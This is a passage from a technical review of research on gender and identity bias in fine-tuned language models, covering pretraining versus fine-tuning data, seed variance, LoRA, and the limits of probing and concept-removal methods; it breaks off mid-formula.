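Steed and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each source contributes. For occupation $y$, encoder version $m$ and sentence template $s$, they fitted

$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m.$$

TPB is the ratio of true positive rates, PRB is the pretrained model's preference for "she" over "he", and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the biographies for that occupation. The last two terms in the regression account for differences between templates and between encoders. The toxicity regression replaces $\pi_y$ with the proportion of toxic mentions of each identity term.

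The table gives their results for the unaltered pretrained model.

| Task | Pretrained bias alone | $R^2$ | Pretrained bias, with data included | Fine-tuning data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.043 | 0.031 | −0.068 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.568 | 0.657 | 0.292 |

For occupations, adding the share of women as a predictor raises the explained variation from 3% to 50% and changes the small effect of pretrained bias from positive to negative. When Steed and colleagues pooled all the pretrained versions, a 10-point increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing pretrained bias by about as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the wrong direction.

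For toxicity, the coefficient on pretrained bias barely changes when the fine-tuning data are included (0.569 to 0.568), so the two sources seem to contribute separately. This doesn't support their claim that the data explain most of the correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning for both tasks. The size of the coefficient is uncertain, because with a different measure of pretrained bias it fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer statistically significant. The fine-tuning data still explain more of the variation than pretrained bias does.

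The regression is also likely to underestimate the effect of pretraining. Probabilities from a few templates are a noisy measure of what an encoder associates with an occupation, while the share of women in the data is known almost exactly. When two causes are correlated and one is measured with more noise, a regression tends to attribute some of its effect to the other. The standard errors may also be too small. The 140 observations for the unaltered model are 28 occupations repeated for five templates, with the same classifier result each time. Treating them as independent could shrink the standard errors by a factor of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. The effect of the data would still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the negative effect of pretrained bias might not be.

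### Changing the fine-tuning data

When Steed and colleagues dropped biographies from the training data until each occupation had as many men as women, the biases hardly changed, and they correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. If the data caused most of the bias, this change should have reduced it.

Orgad and colleagues got a different result from similar subsampling. In their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, it more than halved the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and its share of women. One likely reason is that their biographies still contained pronouns. Balancing the data stops "she" from being useful evidence that someone is not a surgeon, but Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns. Their biographies still had indirect differences in how people write about men and women, which balancing may not remove. Nobody has tested this explanation by balancing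 the same biographies with and without pronouns.

For toxicity, they removed comments that mention the identity terms. The table shows how the resulting biases correlate with those of the ordinary pretrained classifier.

| Fine-tuning data | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | – | 0.64 |
| Without toxic mentions of the terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| Without any mentions of the terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

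The pattern disappears only when the classifier has not been pretrained and its fine-tuning data does not mention the identity term. A pretrained classifier whose fine-tuning data never included "gay" still had much the same biases, presumably because RoBERTa had learned from the web that the word often appears in insults. Steed and colleagues report that their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, a few mentions in the fine-tuning data were enough to give a classifier the same biases.

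The paper's title is therefore justified, because correcting bias in the encoder alone doesn't correct it in the classifier. But in the toxicity experiment, this simple correction to the data didn't work either.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT. Balancing the biographies again failed, so they looked for other words that reveal gender. They searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" and "she", checked by hand that they were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. Bias then fell for every occupation in the pretrained classifier. Editing the data can therefore reduce bias, provided that the edit also removes indirect clues to gender. For toxicity, deletion worked only without pretraining, as Steed and colleagues had also found.

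### Film reviews and seven encoders

Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven public encoders to tell positive from negative reviews on the film site IMDB. The encoders were DistilBERT and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. To test for bias, they made every gendered word in a review male, then female, and compared the classifier's two ratings, each between 0 and 1.

The study used three lists of gendered words, with 5, 17 and 341 pairs. For each list, it compared training on the original reviews, on reviews with the listed words deleted, and on a balanced set containing a male and a female version of every review. It tested seven encoders under nine conditions each, and 57 of the 63 results were highly significant. Of those 57, 41 favoured the male version and 16 favoured the female version.

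The biases are tiny. The largest average difference between male and female versions was 0.013, and most were below 0.005. With 25,000 test reviews, even differences this small are statistically significant.

Deleting or balancing gendered words did not change the size of the biases much, but the choice of encoder did. DistilBERT's biases were about half as large as those of BERT and RoBERTa, and ALBERT's about twice as large. Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the biases most likely come from the pretrained models.

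However, this conclusion relies mostly on their absolute measure, which averages the size of each review's change regardless of direction. If a classifier rates half the reviews 0.005 higher in the male version and the other half 0.005 lower, its absolute bias is 0.005, but its total bias, which takes direction into account, is zero. A classifier whose ratings change whenever the wording does will therefore have absolute bias even if it prefers neither gender.

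Balancing looks more effective by the total measure. For all three word lists, RoBERTa base had a total bias between 0.0016 and 0.0020 with the original reviews and within 0.0002 of zero with balanced ones. Across all encoders and lists in the table, the average size of the total bias was about 0.0022 with gendered words deleted and 0.0011 with balanced data. All the results marked as not significant also come from balanced data. The balanced sets contained twice as many reviews, so more training data may explain part of the improvement. Even so, "little effect" understates the change in total bias, which measures a preference in one direction.

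The differences between encoders don't establish that pretraining is the source either. Jentzsch and Turan describe the seven encoders' pretraining text as similar, so the text is an unlikely reason for ALBERT to have four times the bias of DistilBERT. ALBERT's ratings may just change more with any change of wording. Swapping words unrelated to gender would test this. Less accurate classifiers also tended to have higher absolute bias (a correlation of −0.481).

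### Do the two conclusions conflict?

The two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions. In both, removing gendered words or identity terms from the fine-tuning data left a pretrained classifier's measured bias mostly unchanged. Jentzsch and Turan took this as a sign that the bias comes from pretraining. Steed and colleagues agreed that pretraining makes such edits ineffective, but they also fine-tuned encoders that had not been pretrained and found that the fine-tuning data alone could produce similar biases.

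Jentzsch and Turan had no such control. They suggest repeating the experiment with debiased encoders, but encoders with random weights would be just as useful. If classifiers fine-tuned from random weights also rated male versions of reviews more positively, the bias could come from the training reviews.

The tasks also differ. In the biographies, gender helps predict the label because most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, so a classifier can reduce its training loss during fine-tuning by using gender. There is much less reason to expect "he" to predict a positive film review, so there is less bias to learn from the review data, and any small bias that remains could more easily come from pretraining or chance.

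The studies also measure different things. The film experiment changes gendered words and keeps the rest of the review, while the occupation experiment compares real men and women whose biographies differ in many ways. A classifier could ignore pronouns and still recognise female surgeons less often than male ones. The evidence that bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data is good for occupations and weaker for toxicity. For film reviews, pretraining is a plausible source of the bias, but the experiments don't rule out other sources.

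### One encoder, many fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning the same encoder twice on the same data can also give classifiers with different biases if the random seed differs, because the seed sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Kumar and colleagues showed that the head's starting weights affect how the encoder changes during fine-tuning.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic text in two datasets, Jigsaw and the much smaller HateXplain. They measured equalized odds by comparing texts that mention a topic such as religion with texts that don't. The score is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, so zero is ideal.

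Changing the seed moved this measure by up to 0.05 on Jigsaw, and by 0.15 or more for several models on HateXplain when the topic was religion. DeBERTa-large varied most, from 0.11 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. The spread between models on HateXplain was also about 0.15, so a ranking based on one run of each model could easily reflect the choice of seeds rather than differences between the models.

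If the DeBERTa range comes from eleven runs, the number behind each average in the data-size experiment, the standard deviation is about 0.06. Two classifiers trained the same way would then differ by more than 0.085 about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two training methods would require about 23 classifiers per method. On Jigsaw, where the spread is much smaller, two or three might be enough.

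Random variation between training runs is a bigger problem for Jentzsch and Turan's film study than for Steed and colleagues. Jentzsch and Turan compare the sizes of very small biases and report no repeated runs with different seeds, although retraining with different batch sizes made no clear difference. Steed and colleagues also have only one ordinary pretrained classifier in their regression for each task. But their main finding is that biases follow the same pattern after large changes to the encoder, and random variation would tend to weaken such a correlation rather than create it.

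The amount of fine-tuning data can also affect bias. On Jigsaw, Baldini and colleagues found that equalized odds generally kept improving with more data after accuracy had levelled off. On HateXplain, equalized odds went up and down without a clear trend. The difference in bias between a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one may therefore change between 5,000 and 100,000 examples, and that change may not show up in accuracy.

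They also found that larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlations were weak (−0.357 on Jigsaw and −0.188 on HateXplain). Jentzsch and Turan had found larger biases in larger models of the same family, so neither result should be generalised far.

Baldini and colleagues reduced the gap without changing BERT's encoder or head, by adjusting its output scores and the threshold for calling a text toxic. On Jigsaw, this reduced the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08, but the gap for race only from 0.10 to 0.09. The 0.18 gap therefore doesn't measure a fixed amount of bias in the encoder.

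A linear head on a frozen encoder mostly avoids variation between seeds, but not the large variation between pretraining runs seen in the MultiBERTs experiment.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between freezing and full fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds a trained change $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is the rank. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but at rank 8 the added matrices have only 12,288. At rank 0 the encoder doesn't change, and only the head is trained.

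In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks including hate speech detection, face classification and translation. For hate speech, they tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with five random seeds and compared accuracy and error rates across religions, races, genders and sexualities. Neither method was consistently fairer, and the one that looked fairer could change with the base model. In face classification, LoRA looked less fair on a smaller image model, but the difference disappeared on a stronger one.

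In one experiment, varying the rank from 0 to 768 on a face classification task had little effect on accuracy or fairness. Rank 0 is presumably a head on a frozen encoder, which would make this a rare direct comparison of all three designs. But the experiment covers only one image model, and distinguishing male from female faces may not require changing the encoder much.

The training data again had a large effect when Ding and colleagues trained both language models to translate from Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender, into English. Both models made balanced choices between "he" and "she" after training on balanced translations, and followed stereotypes after training on stereotyped ones. Llama-2 followed them somewhat less when trained with LoRA.

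*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion about hate speech. The paper compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and a method that adds up the weight changes from models tuned on separate groups. None of the methods was consistently less fair over three seeds. Some groups were very small, with only 114 texts about non-binary people, so moderate differences would be hard to detect.

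*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024), however, reports a consistent difference. LoRA preserved more of the original model's bias and toxicity than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks, which the paper attributes to LoRA models staying closer to the original. The results may be compatible, because Ding and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that don't teach a model to be fair, whereas this paper looked at how well tuning removes unwanted behaviour. A method that changes the model less may leave more of a bias in place when the new data would correct it, but otherwise there is no obvious reason for either method to be fairer.

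*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* reports that the link between internal changes and behaviour varied by model. After full fine-tuning, the internal shift correlated with stereotyped answers at −0.82 for Mistral and −0.84 for Llama (a lower value of the internal measure means more bias). The correlation held for both models with LoRA. For Gemma, it was weaker after full fine-tuning and no longer significant with LoRA.

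### Recent comparisons

In a 2026 master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour measured bias in seven encoders before and after fine-tuning them to detect toxic comments, to see whether different measures rank the encoders in the same order. The agreements Hosseinpour highlights are all between measures taken after fine-tuning, so they don't support using a pretrained encoder's bias score to predict which classifier will be fairest.

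The strongest agreement was between gaps in false positive rates and gaps in two versions of AUC. This isn't surprising, because one of those versions measures how often a classifier ranks a toxic comment without a group mention above a harmless comment with one, so it largely captures the same false positives. More interestingly, CEAT-6, an association test on the fine-tuned vectors, also agreed with the false positive gap. It extends WEAT to vectors that depend on context, and compares how strongly male and female names are associated with career and family.

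With only seven encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so it would be easy to miss a moderate relationship between bias before and after fine-tuning. The thesis also compares many pairs of measures, so it would be easy to find a relationship by chance. All seven encoders flagged harmless comments mentioning men more often than those mentioning women, so even the direction of a gap can't be guessed from the usual stereotypes.

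Bias before and after fine-tuning can correlate strongly when the same measure is used at both stages. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same pronoun test on base language models and on versions trained to follow instructions. The training reduced the bias somewhat, but the two versions' preferences across occupations correlated at more than 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. Some of the weak correlations in earlier work may therefore come from comparing different measures. This doesn't contradict the occupation results of Steed and colleagues, because learning to follow instructions is unlike learning from biographies in which gender predicts the label.

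The fine-tuning objective may also affect bias. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared encoders for job matching by how similar their vectors were for men and women in the same occupation. The average similarity was 0.776 for the untuned E5 base model, 0.764 after training it to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant, and 0.599 after training it to match targets generated by the untuned model. The drop to 0.599 suggests a large increase in bias, but it was unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav corrected for the overall arrangement of the vectors. A second benchmark gave some support for an increase. The comparison used no task head, so it can't show how a hiring classifier would treat applicants.

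Few studies directly compare a small head with full fine-tuning on the same text. Orgad and colleagues did so in 2022. The closest recent example is the 2025 study by Arzaghi and colleagues, but it tuned its models with LoRA. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) uses biographies, but only with frozen BERT vectors. *AIM-Fair* (2025) compares training only a linear head with full fine-tuning, but on images. It reports that full fine-tuning on balanced synthetic data improved fairness but made the classifier less accurate, though the gap between synthetic and real images affects both methods.

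A useful text experiment would train a head alone, LoRA and the full model on the same examples, with enough seeds to measure the variation in each. It would also include an encoder with random weights and a version of the data with the indirect clues to gender removed. Most of these pieces exist in separate studies, but those studies use different data, measures and models, so their results are hard to combine.

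## Whether a language model uses the group information a head finds

Much of the probing work on bias relies, often without stating it, on an argument with three steps:

1. A head can predict a person's gender from a model's vectors, so the vectors contain information about gender.
2. The vectors contain this information, so the model uses it.
3. The model uses it, so its output is biased.

The conclusion of step 1 may be too specific, because a head trained with gender labels may have memorised names or may rely on words about nursing that correlate with gender in the data. Step 2 fails if the later layers don't use the direction the head found, just as the balanced surgeon head didn't use gender. Step 3 fails when the model should use gender, for example when a translation system has to choose between "he" and "she".

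A failed probe doesn't show that a model is fair either, because a classifier can favour male surgeons even when a probe can hardly predict gender from the classifier's scores. Most experiments on this question test step 2.

### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the right answer. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, froze both networks, and trained heads to predict tense from the sentence vectors.

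The head reached 82.8% on the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% on the other. Chance is 50% for both. The verbs in the test sentences did not occur in the head's training data, so memorised verbs can't explain the result. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related comparison on the full training data, starting from random word vectors lowered the score from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random word vectors, varying the tense in training made almost no difference.

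Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task. The network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, which didn't help with the task, but a head could still detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this information.

These results show that a model can encode a property its task doesn't require, but they don't quite show that its output is independent of that property. If every training sentence is in the past tense, the network isn't trained to respond to the present tense and may respond oddly. A hiring classifier trained only on men's CVs doesn't need gender for its task, but it could still treat women's CVs differently. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the property and check whether the output changes.

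### Removing a property and watching the output

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's vectors. If BERT needs a word's part of speech to predict the word, removing that information should make its predictions worse.

They removed information with iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). Each round trains a linear head to predict the property and deletes the direction that the head relies on, with the same projection as in the 2020 emotion study. If $w$ holds the head's weights, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

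$$v' = v - (v \cdot w)\,w.$$

For example, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (1, 0.5)$. Then $v \cdot w = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, so $v' = (1, 0.5) - (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.3)$. The head's weighted sum is now $0.24 - 0.24 = 0$. It is also 0 for every other vector after the projection, so the head gives them all the same prediction. A new head may find another direction that still predicts the property, so the method keeps training new heads and repeating the projection until they do barely better than always giving the most common label.

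Elazar and colleagues also used two controls that the emotion study lacked. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the model the correct label for the removed property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

The table shows results for BERT's last layer, with vectors of 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

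| Property | Head's accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

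Heads could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did the language model no harm, whereas removing part-of-speech information did a great deal. The result for grammatical relations is nearly useless, because removing 738 of the 768 directions at random does almost as much harm. Across the six properties, a head's accuracy did not predict how much harm the removal did, though six is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

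BERT's input in this experiment included the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying, which doesn't require information about where phrases end. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in pretraining, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT therefore seems to use this information a little when it predicts a masked word. Whether a model uses gender information will probably also depend on the task, so a null result on one task shouldn't be generalised to others.

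The effects can also vary widely between words. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 74 points for conjunctions but only 9 for nouns. After the removal, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". An average over all words would hide this variation, and an average over all occupations could hide a large effect on a few.

Projection removes only the information a linear head can detect. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, heads on later layers still recovered most of it, with scores only 6 to 13 points lower. They urge caution about causal conclusions for this reason and because a head may use any feature that correlates with the label.

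### When the head leans on the wrong feature

On this second problem, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a head can use a correlated feature even when the property alone would give 100% accuracy.

Suppose a frozen encoder describes each biography with two numbers. The first is evidence about the job (positive for surgeons, negative for nurses) and the second is evidence about gender (positive for men, negative for women). Suppose also that writers stress gender more when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". The four kinds of biography might look like this:

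| Biography | Vector | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.4, 0.3) |

A gender head with weights (0, 1) would classify everyone correctly. But many training methods maximize the boundary's distance from the nearest examples, and logistic regression tends towards the same boundary if trained for long enough. With weights (0, 1), male surgeons and female nurses are only 0.5 from the boundary. With (0.6, 0.8), all four kinds are exactly 1 from it, so training tends to produce a head that partly uses the job.

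The last column shows the result of the projection from the previous section. Before the projection, a job head that uses only the first number gives every surgeon a score of 1, so it is fair. Afterwards it gives male surgeons 0.4 and female surgeons 1.6, so removing "gender" has made it unfair. The removal is also incomplete, since a new head could still predict gender correctly for three of the four kinds. A second round would therefore follow, and as only one direction is left, it would turn every vector into zeros. The job head would then fail completely. In amnesic probing, this failure would count as evidence that the head had relied on gender, which it never did.

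Kumar, Tan and Sharma started with classifiers that should not use the property, because the training data contained only one value of it, and removed the property with the iterative method. On sentence pairs, where the property was the presence of words such as "not" or "never", accuracy fell to chance whenever the property was correlated with the label. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial dataset in which property and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the property moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal.

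The experiments with real text have the weakness mentioned above, since a classifier trained on only one value of a property may still respond to others. The evidence from the artificial data is stronger because the team could change the property directly and measure the response.

Random directions would not reveal this failure, because they rarely coincide with the evidence about the job. Restoring the correct gender label is a better control, because the label can only partly make up for any job evidence that the removal destroyed. Preventing the failure is better still. If the gender head in the example trains only on surgeons, the first number is always 1 and cannot help, so the head has to use gender.

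Other removal methods change the problem but don't solve it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the repeated rounds with one projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. On word vectors, this hid gender from linear heads about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed the remaining information less. In the example, it works perfectly if there are equally many biographies of each kind, because the averages then differ only in the second number. But if 85% of the men are surgeons and 85% of the women are nurses, the averages differ almost as much in job evidence as in gender, and the slant is worse than before. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a nonlinear head to remove information that linear methods miss. It still depends on the head having found the right feature, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma expect any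 method of this kind to have a similar problem.

### Three studies of large language models

Three papers from 2026 apply these ideas to models that generate text. Two are mentioned above, and the third is *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026). In each paper, the model computes the vector from text that includes the words the head needs for its task.

| Study | Models probed | What the head predicts | Text behind the vector | Test of use |
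|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Koevering and Field | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gender of a name, or style of wording | The whole prompt, with the name and the wording | Swapping whole layers, for wording only |
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Whether an answer is stereotyped or correct | The question with the answer attached | Gradient estimates, and switching off features |
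| Pearman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, QwQ | The model's own answer | The token that states the answer | None |

### A name that the head can read

Van Koevering and Field come closest to finding group information that a model encodes but does not use. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once in a style more common among women and once in a style more common among men. In another experiment, they told the model to sign off with one of 20 common first names.

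Linear heads identified the style of wording with an accuracy of up to 0.988 and the gender of the name with up to 0.717, both at layer 5 of 28. Only the wording had a significant effect on the responses, so the paper concludes that the network encodes explicit gender cues but that these cues don't influence what it writes.

The evidence that a model ignores the group information it encodes is weaker than it looks because it seems to come from two different models. The paper trains the heads on the small Llama model, but the responses in the name experiment appear to come from GPT-4, which the paper uses unless it states otherwise. Both measurements have to come from the same model to show this.

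The evidence that names have no effect is also stronger for some measures than for others. In job applications, the average reading-ease score was 34.3 for the female style and 30.7 for the male style, but 32.6 with women's names and 32.4 with men's, so the name clearly matters less than the style. But emails averaged 202 words with women's names and 211 with men's, compared with 201 and 212 for the two styles. Neither difference in length is significant, but the data can't rule out that the name affects length about as much as the style does.

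The two accuracies don't measure how well the model encodes each cue. The vectors are averages over the whole prompt, so a style that runs through the text affects them much more than a single name does. Simply counting hedges (words like "maybe") would probably identify the style too, since emails in the female style averaged 9.0 and the others 3.3. With only 20 names, the head could also have memorised which are female. Better tests would use the vector of the name itself and hold out some names from training.

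The input-layer results are also puzzling, because both heads scored about 0.5. An average of input vectors should reveal hedges and names fairly well, and the *CogBias* probes scored over 99% at that stage. Something may have gone wrong in extracting the vectors.

Van Koevering and Field tested whether the model uses the gendered wording that a head finds. They replaced a layer's vectors for a prompt in the female style with those for its male-style version and measured how much the prediction of the next word changed. The effect was largest in the early layers, and largest of all at layer 0, where the head could not detect the style. But replacing a whole layer brings in everything about the other prompt, including its length and exact words, so the test mainly confirms that different prompts lead to different responses. Swapping the vectors of two prompts in the same style would show how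 much of the effect is unrelated to gendered wording.

Adding the head's direction to the vectors while the model wrote came closer to testing the direction itself. Moderate amounts in the female direction made the text more hesitant, and large amounts either way made it incoherent.

Casual, hesitant requests probably get plainer answers whoever makes them. Van Koevering and Field suggest that wording may act as a proxy for gender. But if the model wrote plainer letters because it took the user for a woman, a woman's name should have had some of the same effect, and in their results it didn't. Women would still get plainer documents on average if they write such requests more often, so this harm can occur even if the model has no concept of gender.

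The size of the harm is uncertain, partly because the rewritten prompts differ in quality. Human raters gave the male-style versions 4.33 out of 5 for realism, about the same as real prompts, but gave the female-style versions only 3.35, so some of the effect may be a response to unrealistic prompts.

### Stereotyped answers and the last layer

Tumurchuluun and colleagues asked where stereotypes are easiest to read in a network and where they affect the answer most. They used questions from MBBQ, a test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that covers six social categories. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a taxi by phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. A further sentence makes clear it was the grandson.

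The heads were trained on the question with either the correct answer ("grandson") or the stereotyped one ("grandfather") attached. They did best in the middle layers, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.90.

A head that reads a text containing "grandfather" doesn't need to detect a stereotype in the model. The labels are also a problem because the extra sentence always contradicts the stereotype, which makes the stereotyped answer the wrong one. The heads may therefore have learned to recognise answers that don't fit the text. Reversing the evidence, so that the grandfather did struggle and "grandson" is the wrong answer, would test this. If a head then labels "grandson" as stereotyped, it is detecting errors.

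To estimate influence on the answer, they used attribution patching. It compares a layer's vectors $a$ in two runs of the model, for example with and without the extra sentence, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the answer's margin $m$ over its strongest competitor:

$$\text{Attr} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

The estimate approximates how much replacing the vectors would change the margin, without running the model again for every layer. It was largest at the final layer in all three models. The heads had already peaked by 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

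Readability and influence are different, but the distance between the peaks, which the paper takes as evidence of this, is weak evidence. The model computes its answer from the final layer, so everything that affects the answer has to show up there. One would therefore expect a late peak for almost any property, including ones unrelated to stereotypes. Running the same comparison on neutral questions, such as the colour of a car, would show whether the stereotype result is special.

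Their last and most direct experiment used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of at most a few thousand active "features" from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Two of the study's four feature sets were far less sparse. The team picked features that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured bias on a second benchmark, SHADES.

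In the Llama-Scope set, 123 of the 139 features with a written description matched the social category they had been chosen for. Their effects on bias were much harder to predict. Switching off a feature lowered measured bias in 62.5% of cases in this set and 43.4% in another set for the same model. For disability, switching features off raised bias by 0.280 on average in Llama-Scope and lowered it by 0.090 in the set for Gemma.

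Significant reductions made up 9.6% of the tests in Llama-Scope and between 1.8% and 4.3% in the other sets. If these are ordinary two-sided tests at the 5% level, about 2.5% would show significant reductions by chance. Only the Llama-Scope result is clearly above that rate, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. Still, the experiment shows why a feature's meaning does not reliably predict its effect. A feature for old age might help the model apply a stereotype about the elderly, or help it use evidence against one.

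### Heads that predict the model's own answer

Pearman and colleagues studied whether asking a model to reason step by step reduces gender bias or only hides it. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped option, an anti-stereotyped option and an "unknown" option, which is always correct. They trained heads with a hidden layer to predict which type of answer the model had given. Many of the heads predicted this correctly most of the time, with or without reasoning, and they conclude that gender bias stays embedded in the vectors.

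The conclusion doesn't follow, because the vectors may already contain the model's answer. According to the main text, they come from the reasoning, but according to the appendix, they come from the answer token, after the model has chosen. The options appear in random order, so the token "1" alone doesn't reveal the type of answer, but the vector can also carry information about what option 1 was. If a model picked its answers at random, the vector would still show which option it had picked, and the head could match its answers perfectly even though the model had no bias. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that leakage may have inflated their results.

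The heads also had too few examples of answers other than "unknown". On 2,836 ambiguous questions from the benchmark BBQ, Qwen2.5-32B answered "unknown" 99.86% of the time without reasoning, which leaves about one stereotyped answer and three anti-stereotyped ones. A head that always predicts "unknown" would agree with the model almost perfectly. Several heads had an agreement of 0.998 and an F1 score of 0.499, the same scores such a head would get. The paper reports this problem and excludes the model's results on two of the four datasets.

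The same baseline helps in judging the remaining results. On questions about money and status, the head at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the model 73.5% of the time, while always predicting "unknown" would have given 95.1%. The training gave rare answers extra weight, which lowers plain agreement. The head at layer 16 reached 99.7% with an F1 score of 0.921, clearly beating the baseline. On StereoSet, another benchmark, the test set had only 40 questions, 8 of which got a biased answer, so each answer moves the result by 2.5 points.

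Training the head to predict probabilities could avoid the shortage. The models assign a probability to every option even when they choose "unknown", so one could measure how far the model leans towards the stereotype on each question. Taking the vector before the reasoning starts would prevent the head from reading the answer. If the head could still predict the lean, the model would have been inclined towards its answer from the start. Showing that the vector causes the answer would still require an intervention, and the study doesn't include one for these heads.

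The paper's results on behaviour, which didn't require a head, are more informative. Reasoning raised the share of "unknown" answers on BBQ from 43.2% to 76.1% for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5-7B on StereoSet, it lowered the share from 81.6% to 74.5% in the main table and from 53.3% to 49.0% in the appendix. The levels differ between the two tables, but both show a drop, so asking for reasoning is not a reliable way to reduce bias.

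### What probing adds to prompting

BERT can't answer questions in words, so researchers needed a head to get a judgement from it. If a model writes text, researchers can send it the same request with two different names. Any difference in the responses is a difference in treatment, and no head can distort the comparison. Prompting is therefore the better method for testing whether a model treats groups differently. Van Koevering and Field's clearest finding, that wording changes the response, came from prompts alone.

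Probing is more useful for finding out why outputs differ. In the taxi example, given the extra sentence, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but still answered "grandfather" in Dutch. As Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out, the model might represent the stereotype more strongly in Dutch, or a similar representation might have more influence on the answer. These explanations can't be told apart from the outputs alone, and they may call for different remedies.

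Prompts also reveal little when a model nearly always gives the safe answer, as Qwen2.5-32B did. Sun and colleagues found that alignment made Llama 3 reject stereotypes when asked directly but made its word associations more biased, so safe answers to one kind of question are only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. A head could help identify which groups or topics to test with less obvious prompts, and the model's answers would then show whether it is biased about them.

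Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the original model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues note that probing remains useful when other people will build on the vectors, as with an employer's stored vectors of applicants.

In other cases, a useful next step is to change only what the head has found. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be a layer's vectors for the same request with a man's name and a woman's name, and let $p$ be the head's gender direction, scaled to length 1. The vector

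$$h_1' = h_1 + \big((h_2 - h_1) \cdot p\big)\,p$$

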